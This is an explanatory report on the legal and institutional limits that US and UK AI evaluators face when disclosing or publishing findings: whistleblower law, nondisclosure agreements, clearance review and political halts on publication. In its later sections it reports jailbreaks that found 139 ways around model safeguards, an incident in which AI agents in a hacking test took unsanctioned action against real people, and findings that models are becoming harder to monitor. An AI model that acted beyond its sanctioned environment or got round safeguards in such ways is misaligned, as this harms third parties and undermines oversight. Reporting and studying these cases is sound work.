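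The 2012 law also covers censorship of research, which it defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". But the employee must reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law or will cause one of the other listed harms. The administration's halt on the centre's published assessments would not be enough by itself. A tester would have to connect it to something specific, such as hospitals that could have protected themselves if they had known.

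A disclosure to the public is protected only if it also meets two conditions: the information is not classified, and its release is not "specifically prohibited by law". The Supreme Court interpreted the last phrase in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, an air marshal, had told a reporter in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight missions during a hijacking alert. The agency dismissed him under its own regulations on sensitive security information. The Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two because "law" here meant a statute, not an agency regulation. So NIST can't remove a tester's protection by writing a stricter rule, though Congress can by passing a statute.

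### Gag agreements

An agency can't avoid whistleblower laws by having staff sign nondisclosure agreements. The National Whistleblower Center (2026) noted in a comment to the government that any such agreement for federal employees must state that it does not override their right to report wrongdoing. The required wording covers reports to Congress and to inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within agencies. Agencies don't always comply. Wagner (2026) reported in *Watchdog* in August that the National Security Agency's nondisclosure agreements fell short of whistleblower law.

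In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, proposed a standard agreement for staff across the government. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) covered "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information", including material about decisions agencies had not yet made. Most of an evaluator's work involves such information. OPM cited damaging leaks, including the personal details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement employees, and argued that the form only recorded existing duties. This argument is less convincing because the main text described the federal ethics rules as a ban on unauthorised disclosure of nonpublic information, while a footnote described a narrower ban on using such information for private interests.

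Protect Democracy (2026) and other groups objected that the draft was a prior restraint, meaning it stopped speech in advance. In November two House Democrats introduced a bill to block it, according to Wagner (2026), in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*. OPM went ahead on 7 December with a narrower version. Scott (2026), in *Over 31,000 Public Comments Later, Federal Employee Disclosure Form Still Draws Criticism*, reports that this version dropped a five-year ban on disclosures by former employees without written approval. The form is now an "acknowledgment", and agencies can choose whether to use it. Where they do, staff who refuse to sign may face reassignment or discipline. It is too early to know whether Commerce will adopt it.

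*MacLean* limits what such a form can do, because an agency's policy doesn't become a statute when an employee signs it. But an employee who has just signed a warning about "protected government information" may not know that, and may not want to spend years proving it.

### Company secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose company secrets without legal authority. Violators can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their jobs. The Act covers trade secrets, processes and "operations", among other things. The appeals court in MacLean's case gave it as an example of a law specific enough to remove whistleblower protection for a public disclosure.

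One could argue that the hospital result isn't a company secret, because the government produced the number and "seven out of ten" doesn't explain how the model works. But the Act expressly includes information that an agency learns through "any examination or investigation", and the abilities of an unreleased product are commercially sensitive. Prosecutions are rare, so there is little case law to guide a tester. A careful lawyer would probably advise assuming that the Act applies until the company announces the model.

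### The right to inform Congress

American evaluators are much freer than British ones to approach legislators. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft barred federal workers from approaching Congress except through their departments. Congress responded in 1912 with the Lloyd–La Follette Act, which gives employees a right to provide information to either house, a committee or a single member, so an evaluator does not need the Commerce Secretary's permission to do so.

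The 1912 law gives employees no remedy if their agency retaliates, so in practice they have to rely on the whistleblower laws. Those laws protect disclosures to Congress about the same kinds of wrongdoing and danger, without the exception for information whose release a statute prohibits. The Trade Secrets Act could still be an obstacle, but it bans only disclosures "not authorized by law", and a tester could argue that the right to inform Congress authorizes them.

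### Political activity

The Hatch Act bars federal employees from working for the success or failure of a party or candidate while on duty, while in a government building, or by using their official authority. Even off duty, they may not solicit political donations, with a few exceptions for union members. Most may campaign for a candidate in their own time, but senior career executives and staff at some security agencies face tighter limits.

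Supporting a law on AI isn't partisan activity merely because one party favours it. While off duty, a tester could publicly back a pause in AI training, and could even urge people to vote for a candidate who supports one. Campaigning for that candidate from the office would break the Hatch Act, and so would using the centre's name to influence the vote. British civil servants at the same level usually need permission for national political activity.

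### Commerce's rules for its scientists

The Commerce Department's main order on public communications, which dates from 2008, treats "fundamental research communications" more generously than other official statements. These concern research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Managers who review them may not base approval on the findings' implications for policy or budgets. NIST's scientific integrity policy is also meant to protect findings from political interference, but papers must still pass internal review.

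This works well for a paper on how to measure hacking ability but poorly for the hospital result, because the order excludes proprietary and classified information from fundamental research. A scientist who goes beyond the findings to say what the government should do about them is also making an ordinary official statement, which needs clearance. Staff may speak to the press as private citizens, but they must make clear that they are doing so and can't release confidential material.

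In May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal science to be reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review, among other standards. It also directs agencies to allow for dissenting views and to protect staff who hold alternative scientific opinions.

The dispute is about who enforces the standards. The order has the agency head select a senior appointee for this job, with the power to correct scientific information and refer staff for discipline. Critics fear that a political official could cite "uncertainty" to punish inconvenient findings. AI evaluations would be an easy target because outsiders can't reproduce tests on an unreleased model, and small changes in prompting can change the results.

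The 2025 order also suspended Biden-era scientific integrity policies and required agencies to apply the policies in force on 19 January 2021 until they wrote new ones. The 2008 communications order predates that cutoff, so this part of the 2025 order left it in place. The 2025 order so changed a tester's formal permission to discuss published research less than it changed the risk that a political appointee would judge it.

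### How easily the government can dismiss an evaluator

Most permanent federal employees can appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Whistleblowers who face retaliation from their agency can also complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases. The employee has to prove that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The agency then has to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This test favours the employee, but it depends on bodies that have become less independent. In early 2025 the president dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and more than a dozen inspectors general.

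The administration has also removed some staff from this system by moving them into Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career staff whose work influences policy. They can't appeal to the Board, and the statutory ban on retaliation against whistleblowers doesn't cover them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), an order of 3 June, moved the first employees into the category. In the order, the White House argues that an elected president must be able to remove people who perform badly in influential jobs, and says that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct.

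About 8,000 employees moved to Schedule Policy/Career, fewer than the 50,000 OPM had estimated. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) found more than 4,800 positions on the list. Most were managerial, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention transferred epidemiologists and physicians. Bednar, a law professor, expects later orders to go further. Unions and other groups have sued to stop the change.

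The new category does not appear to cover the US centre's testers. The Federal Register list includes four NIST position descriptions, all for policy advisers or their supervisors and none for scientists or engineers. It doesn't show which part of NIST the advisers work in, so some of them could belong to the centre. If they do, moving them closer to the White House would not restore their protection, because under the order a reorganisation does not change a position's status.

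A future order could plausibly include testers, because the centre writes guidance and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration interprets "policy" jobs to include those of people who work with proposed regulations or guidance. The stronger objection to including testers is that measuring a model's hacking ability is not making policy, even if policymakers use the results.

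Commerce promises whistleblower protection to staff in the new category. The Department of Commerce's *Schedule Policy/Career Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2026) copies most of the statutory wording, including the protection for disclosures to Congress. But employees must complain within 30 days to the department's own lawyers, who either decide the complaint or choose an official to decide it. Under the policy, the employee can't appeal to a higher body. McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says the system preserves whistleblower protections. On paper it mostly does, but it seems unlikely to reassure somebody whose complaint is about the department's leadership.

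The administration has also dismissed some career staff outside this category, citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In October, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that such dismissals violate civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*). In December, another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the administration eventually wins this argument, the difference between a tester and a policy adviser may matter much less.

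### A dangerous model five weeks before release

The tester with the hospital result is a permanent employee outside the new category. The manager has filed the result and told the tester to move on. The company plans to release the model in five weeks, and the tester has good reason to think it hasn't fixed the problem.

The table applies only to disclosures that meet the whistleblower law's test for danger or wrongdoing. "Protected" means the agency cannot legally punish the tester for the disclosure.

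| Whom the tester tells | Unclassified result | Classified result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Protected by statute, but not by the First Amendment | Same, if the supervisor has clearance and a need to know |
| Inspector general | Protected, even if it includes company secrets | Protected through a secure channel |
| Member of Congress | Protected from retaliation, with some legal doubt about company secrets | Protected only in some cases |
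| Reporter | Possibly protected, but not if it includes company secrets | Not protected, and probably a crime |

Telling the supervisor again is the least dangerous choice and creates a record, but the supervisor has already received the score. The tester should say that patients are at risk and that nobody has warned the hospitals, because a score alone looks like routine work.

The inspector general is probably the best next step. The office can legally receive company secrets and must generally keep the tester's identity confidential. It can investigate whether officials suppressed the result, but it can't order the company to delay the model. Five weeks is also a short time for an investigation.

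A member of Congress can act faster, for example by calling the Commerce Secretary that afternoon. If the result is classified, the law protects the tester for disclosing it only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. A result that Commerce classified could therefore qualify, unless the test used the NSA's secret methods, but a result that the NSA classified would not. Either NSA case could easily happen, because NIST says its agreements with companies support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part. The tester would also have to use a secure channel, since most congressional offices can't store classified documents.

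A tester who tells a reporter that "officials are sitting on evidence that an AI system could endanger hospitals" may reveal no company secret, and the whistleblower law might protect the statement. Adding the company's name, the model's name and the success rate makes the warning much more useful, but it also exposes the tester to the Trade Secrets Act, whose penalties include a possible prison sentence and automatic loss of the job.

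A tester who gave a reporter the classified version could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years in prison for each offence and has no public-interest defence. The tester would almost certainly lose their security clearance too, and under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Merit Systems Protection Board can't review the reasons for that decision. A later book or article would also need official review, a duty the Supreme Court upheld for a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). A member of Congress who received the result could read it aloud at a hearing without risking prosecution, because the Constitution protects what members say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

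## How a report is reviewed before publication

AISI's founding paper, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promised to share findings "appropriately" with the public and others. Three months later, AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) set a narrower aim, to publish "a select portion" of results. The institute would restrict anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It would also keep its methods confidential so that companies could not prepare their models to pass the tests.

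AISI did not explain who would make the selection, and outsiders still don't fully know. The institute has described how it checks its science, but there is no public account of how press officers or ministers handle the text afterwards. NIST, the parent of the US centre, has published much more of its procedure. With the two bodies' published accounts, a reader can follow the hospital report most of the way from draft to release. Reviewers might correct it, remove dangerous detail, soften it or delay it, and someone who reads only the final version often can't tell which of these happened.

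### Checking the science

AISI does much of its review before a test begins. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, staff first draft a report containing the methods, the scoring rules and the headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers comment on the plans, and AISI approves the draft before the team starts work on the model.

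In the hospital case, the draft might state that a success rate above half means the model can attack a weakly defended hospital without help. If the model then succeeds in seven out of ten attempts, it is harder to argue that the result means something milder. But AISI doesn't appear to publish these advance drafts, so outsiders can't compare them with the final report.

Five people typically review a finished manuscript at NIST: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the Editorial Review Board, whose chair then makes a quick final check. NIST asks them to confirm that the data support the conclusions, and requires authors to state the uncertainty of every measurement. If the board rejects a paper, under NIST policy it must tell the authors which changes would win approval.

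The rule on uncertainty would make the hospital report more accurate. The model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, so by a standard calculation its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. If the previous model failed all ten attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 30 percent. The new model is then almost certainly better, though by an unknown amount, and hospitals should still worry.

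Another NIST rule suits AI less well. NIST evaluates commercial products only under a formal agreement, and authors should avoid product names where possible. *WERBiage*, an older note from the board, lists brand names among the three main reasons for returning manuscripts. Omitting names prevents free advertising in a paper about thermometers, but a hospital reading an AI evaluation needs to know which model attacked the simulated network.

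The US centre has formal agreements with companies but still names some products. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* repeated the centre's finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. The same post described a competition with more than 250,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, and some did much worse than others. But the post didn't name any of the 13, possibly because several AI companies were partners in that research.

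It is unclear whether the board that reviews NIST's journal papers also reviews the centre's assessments of models. NIST's review policy has changed recently. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, August 2025) describes the design of a survey asking NIST staff about the new policy, but the answers don't appear to be public.

Technical review can fail when reviewers are rushed or too few people can see the work. AISI limits access to each test to staff who need it, and uses code names for companies and exercises. This protects the companies' secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who might spot a mistake. Advance approval also misses some errors. AISI acknowledged in its *Incident Report* (2026) that some runs of a July 2026 test had faulty instructions, and it is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified.

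### Removing dangerous detail

Security reviewers look for information hazards, which are true findings that could help someone do harm if published. The score in the hospital report is fairly safe to publish, since an attacker learns only that such an attack is possible. The steps the model took through the network are much more dangerous, and so is any trick for getting past its safeguards. The model's name may be hazardous until the company fixes the problem. A recipe for a biological weapon would stay dangerous, so reviewers should remove it permanently.

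AISI seems more cautious about some subjects than others. It publishes a good deal about hacking, but in *Our Research Agenda* it declined to detail its work on "dual-use science", research with both beneficial and harmful applications. It added that it couldn't publish the full scope of its methods in any field.

The argument for this check is strong, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once it is online. But removing detail also stops outside scientists from repeating the test. If the company calls the hospital simulation unrealistic, those scientists can't find out who is right.

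Reviewers also have an incentive to remove too much, because they may face an inquiry if they let a dangerous paragraph through, but hardly anyone will notice if they cut a harmless one. A sensible reviewer would ask what a sentence would let an attacker do that they couldn't do already. AISI hasn't said publicly who makes these decisions or what standard they apply.

### Wording and clearance

British civil servants need clearance to publish official material, but AISI has published no account of who gives it for a technical report. It is not known whether a minister routinely sees the text, or what happens if the minister objects.

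The American rules are easier to find. Under the Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), the hospital report falls outside the exemption for fundamental research, so a public affairs office must also approve it before officials give it to the press. PEER (2010), a group that supports public employees, called the research exemption a limited "carve-out". Press officers may help with "presentation, style, and logistics" but must not alter the substance of the science.

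It is hard to separate presentation from substance. Suppose the evaluators write:

> The model took over a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts, and hospitals should prepare now for attacks like this.

A press officer returns this version:

> The model completed a simulated healthcare exercise in seven of ten attempts, but testers had disabled its safeguards. Close work with the developer is strengthening those safeguards further.

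Everything in the second version could be true. It keeps the score, and its point about safeguards is fair. But a hospital manager would probably find it reassuring, because it moves the bad news into a subordinate clause, changes "took over a network" to "completed an exercise", and drops the advice to hospitals.

The evaluators would struggle to reverse this edit under Commerce's rules. They can appeal against changes that affect scientific accuracy, and should get a written ruling within two working days, but the new sentence is accurate. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), an order that took effect in August, probably wouldn't help either, because it deals mainly with investigations of misconduct. Misconduct includes falsification, which covers changing or omitting results so that the record becomes inaccurate, but the press officer changed no results.

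A real British press release has a similar structure. AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and the government announced it in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The government put the admission that "every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass" in a clause beginning with "while", and made "huge strides are being made" the main clause.

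The optimism had some basis. AISI's testers had needed only minutes to find a general way around the rules of one generation of models, but several hours for the next. The release also reported the bad news. Without an earlier draft, nobody outside government can tell whether someone softened the sentence or wrote it that way from the start. Deliberate interference usually comes to light through drafts and emails, as it did when political appointees tried to change disease reports at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2020.

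### The release date

A report can also be accurate and blunt but arrive too late. AISI's early plan started with quick automated tests, which would take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If a result was worrying, more careful testing would take another one to two weeks, and if the concern remained, experts would then work on it for several weeks. The most alarming findings would therefore take the longest to confirm. In the hospital case, this could use up all five weeks before the model's release.

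Someone then has to choose a publication date. Publishing before launch could reveal a product the company hasn't announced, and the company may want to comment on the draft. After launch, officials may prefer to wait for a summit or a minister's speech. AISI doesn't appear to have set itself a public deadline.

In the United States, NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) required "timely clearance" and prohibited "unreasonable delay", but it didn't define either in days. It is unclear whether that order remained in force after the suspension of Biden-era integrity policies in 2025. Commerce's August 2026 order has no similar rule on clearance, although it lets NIST keep policies that don't conflict with it.

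Commerce gives managers at most 14 days to review personal writing, such as an article a tester writes at home about the centre's work. Official reports have no equivalent deadline. When managers review personal writing, they may look only for restricted information, ethics violations and views that readers could mistake for the department's.

Staff may issue an official statement without prior approval when there is an imminent risk to life or property. Relying on this exception five weeks before a launch would be risky for a tester, and the exception doesn't override other laws, including the trade secrets law.

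A manager can easily justify delaying a report. One who asks for 50 more runs may be right, because ten attempts can prove little, or may want the launch to happen before publication. The delay can also become permanent, as seems to have happened with a NIST report on a red-teaming exercise.

### When the test is classified

The US centre's agreements with companies allow it to test models in classified settings. There, testers can use secret intelligence about how attackers work, and can imitate real hospital systems without revealing their weaknesses to criminals.

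But classification makes secrecy the default. An unclassified report can be published once its reviewers have no more objections, while a classified one stays secret until an official with the right authority releases it. A new document that draws on classified material normally inherits the classification. Facts that are harmless on their own can also become classified when combined. If testers use a secret attack method in the hospital simulation, they may be unable to publish even an ordinary-looking score.

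Classifying a report also weakens its technical review. Every reader needs a security clearance and a reason to see the report. This excludes most outside scientists and perhaps some of NIST's usual five readers, so reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes.

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, forbids classifying information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment. This is a good rule, but the people most likely to complain about a breach usually can't see the classified document.

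### Review for life

Some American evaluators also accept personal duties that continue after they leave. An ordinary security clearance requires its holder to protect secrets for life. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence generally also agree to submit later writing on related subjects for government review before publication. This review requirement is separate from NIST's procedure and covers everything they write on those subjects, including a memoir or an opinion article about AI hacking ten years later.

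Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. The government did not argue in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled against him without hearing oral argument and awarded the government his profits. It reasoned that an author may not know which details are harmful, so the agency needs a chance to check. Justice Stevens and two colleagues dissented, calling this a prior restraint on criticism of the government.

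In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former employees of national security agencies challenged the current review system. They argued that reviewers took too long, applied standards too vague to predict, and could favour authors whose opinions they liked. One plaintiff, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited about eight months for clearance to publish a book on the abuse of detainees. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021, holding that the agencies' rules were reasonable under *Snepp*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

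An eight-month wait would be especially damaging for an AI evaluator. Open-weight models catch up so quickly at hacking that criminals might already have the ability a former tester warned about by the time the warning cleared review. The government is right that an author can't always recognise a secret, which justifies a check but not an indefinite one. In another CIA case, in 1972, the same appeals court said reviewers should respond within 30 days.

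### What AISI has released

AISI's publications offer some evidence of how its review works in practice, although they can't reveal what reviewers stopped.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, named the product and gave specific results. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI explained that because the simulation had no active defenders, AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected system. It also advised organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems.

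This caveat made the warning more precise and, unlike the press officer's edit, left the advice in place. But Anthropic's earlier announcement had made publication easier.

The August 2026 disclosure was a harder case because it embarrassed AISI itself. On 28 July, staff discovered that AI agents in a hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Out-Law News reported that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI told the public a week later, on 4 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). By then it had notified the online platform involved and contacted others affected.

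AISI identified the Anthropic and OpenAI models responsible and published a technical report. It admitted that it hadn't reconsidered the risks of its testing set-up quickly enough as models improved, and that better monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner. It also said it planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and didn't resume most of its testing until about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

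AISI might not have been able to keep the incident secret, since people outside the institute had seen some of the agents' actions. But it could have waited for someone else to reveal it, or published a brief statement without admitting mistakes. Some of the disclosure's language did flatter AISI. It said the institute exists to find such behaviour by "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation", even though the agents had reached real people.

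In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stated that "Alignment is not solved", meaning that developers can't yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some "faster than we anticipated". A reviewer who wanted to protect AISI's reputation might have cut that phrase, because it shows that the institute had expected slower change.

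Like the directors' letter, the December report is weak evidence of independence, because it appeared two days after Burnham's announcement, when alarming findings supported the government's position. AISI also gave results for a model called DERWENT without revealing whose it was, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 noted in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If the company hadn't announced the model, this was a reasonable compromise, since the public got the results and the company kept its secret. In the hospital case, the same approach could warn hospitals before launch, though they wouldn't know which product to watch for.

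AISI's researchers have some freedom to add personal opinions. After the institute published an earlier report on the same subject in May, Taylor posted about it on the forum LessWrong and noted that the comments were personal. Taylor described current oversight of AI as "pretty decent" but warned that it could become much harder. It is unclear whether anyone at AISI had to approve the post, or would have approved a gloomier one.

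None of these releases is known to have gone ahead against a minister's wishes. The share of its findings that AISI publishes also cannot be calculated. AISI had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025, and its trends report presented aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI has not said how many other results it kept private, or how many of those it withheld because they were dangerous to publish.

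## When political leaders stop an agency from publishing

Reviewers at NIST read one text at a time. To stop the hospital report, they have to find a problem with it, such as a weak sample or a dangerous paragraph, which the authors can usually fix before resubmitting. Political leaders can tell an agency to stop publishing a whole class of findings without objecting to any particular report or even reading one.

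An order to publish nothing leaves the authors with little to argue about. Commerce staff can appeal if a press officer changes a scientific claim, but this order changes no claims. More evidence doesn't help either, because a tester who runs the hospital attack another 50 times will have a better report but still can't publish it. Whistleblower law doesn't protect a complaint about the halt alone. The order also applies to future reports, some of which will probably never be written because busy staff won't spend a month polishing something no one will read.

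A blanket order to stop publishing is sometimes reasonable. Elected leaders answer for what an agency publishes in its own name, and few of them can judge whether a given paragraph about hacking is dangerous. If a new model has just alarmed the security agencies, a halt to all publication for a few weeks may be sensible while officials work out what is safe to release. But someone has to end the pause, and that person will get the blame if something goes wrong.

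### The NIST report on 139 attacks

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning for security, in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, as part of NIST's ARIA programme. WIRED reported on the exercise in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises that reporting.

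The targets included Llama, Meta's freely downloadable language model; Synthesia's video avatar generator; Anote, a platform for building AI models; and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. The companies sent representatives. The teams judged the systems against AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, which covers harms such as disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional bonds with chatbots.

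Participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups to someone who asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants got other systems to reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also found that some categories in NIST's guide were defined so vaguely that they were of little use in practice.

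The criticism of the government testing guide may have been the most valuable part, because anyone planning their own tests would want to know that parts of the guide don't work. Companies can patch individual attacks, but the details could help attackers until then, so there was a case for holding back some of the 139. It is much harder to see a security reason for hiding the guide's flaws.

NIST never published the report. A participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short post on a Williams College website, and told readers to "draw your own conclusions" from the date, January 2025. Donald Trump returned to office that month. The post is good evidence that a written report existed and was not published, but the participant only hints at the reason.

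The only public accounts of why the findings were not published come from people who spoke to WIRED anonymously. Several said the findings were withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One participant suspected political hostility to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce and NIST declined to comment.

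If the main account is right, this is a slightly odd case of political suppression, closer to self-censorship by an agency than to a ban. The word "incoming" suggests that officials made the decision before the new administration took over, so nobody in it had to ask for the report to be withheld. NIST's managers or Biden's appointees would have guessed what their successors would dislike. The new administration has had almost two years to release the report, though, and doesn't appear to have done so.

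A former NIST employee told WIRED that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The comparison seems too strong without an example. But if publishing was already very difficult under Biden, the change of president only partly explains why studies went unpublished.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that called for this kind of red-teaming. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework. NIST's staff could consult their unpublished report while making these changes, but companies that used the framework had no access to it.

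### What the US centre had published

Before June 2026, the US centre regularly published assessments of named models, the best known of which were of Chinese systems. It released a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Between the two, it tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, this was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but trailed the leading American ones.

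Findings about American models tended to reach the public in other ways. In its early days the centre announced a joint pre-deployment test with Britain, which NIST includes in a list of releases. By September 2025 the centre was leaving more to the companies. That month NIST announced that the centre had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

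NIST doesn't appear to have said how many of the 40-plus evaluations completed by May 2026 it made public. The three evaluations of Chinese models may not count towards that total, because it covers tests under agreements with developers, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is known to have one. So the centre was probably keeping most of its results private well before anyone ordered it to. The halt stopped a fairly small flow of public reports, but those reports were most of what outsiders had.

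In a smaller retreat in May, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about its new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer. TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* found that the old address led to the centre's general website, which lacked those details. The deletion probably hid very little, because NIST's own announcement of the agreements seems to have stayed online.

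### The halt of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order invites companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. The period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are powerful enough to fall under the scheme (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The NSA, the Treasury and the cyber defence agency CISA must also develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026) pointed out in the letter asking the White House to let the centre publish.

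A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo identified one of them as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The reported motive was growing fear that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

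Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. An agency that has just won control of model testing has an interest in being the only one that speaks about it, though the security concern may also be sincere.

In the statement that Gizmodo quotes, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither explained nor denied the halt. She told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

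### The Kimi K3 assessment

The halt was partial. On 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's story, the centre and AISI released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, so the assessment came out in time to be useful.

The evaluation also reported specific results. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.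 The testers repeated AISI's earlier caveat that the simulated network has no active defenders.

It is unclear why officials did not block this assessment. Perhaps they allowed it because Kimi K3 was foreign and already public, so the results exposed no American company's secrets. The results also suggested that American models were well ahead. Or perhaps officials saw no point in blocking it, since AISI could have published without its American partner.

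If reports on foreign models can appear while reports on American ones can't, readers will get a distorted picture even if every report is accurate. Kimi K3 was the weaker hacker here. The text also mentions that four closed models had already completed the simulated attack, two of them in six and seven of ten attempts, but doesn't name them. A hospital's security manager would learn a lot about the less dangerous product. (The American companies do at least put safeguards on the versions they sell, and the testers had switched those off.)

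The centre still publishes evaluations of Chinese models, but it seems to have stopped reporting whether they repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship. The AI Action Plan had directed it to research this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August that the centre had reportedly stopped releasing such findings. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking, but that could have an innocent explanation, since the testers had a week and called their work preliminary. It would also be strange for this White House to suppress evidence of Chinese propaganda that it had asked for.

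### White House direction of the centre

The centre had little leadership to resist any of this. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was its director for four days in April before the White House removed him. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the centre since then.

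The centre still had no permanent director in November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press investigation. In it, two former officials described the request to report informally to a White House office.

The president may direct the executive branch, and the centre formally answers to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, so it was never independent in the way a court is. The informality is more worrying, because a formal transfer would produce a document that Congress could read and a named official whom it could question. Under an informal arrangement, a White House adviser can phone about an awkward result, and Commerce can truthfully say that it is still in charge.

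Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" set policy. Others argued that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, a serious argument given how little money it has. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he announced the force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies.

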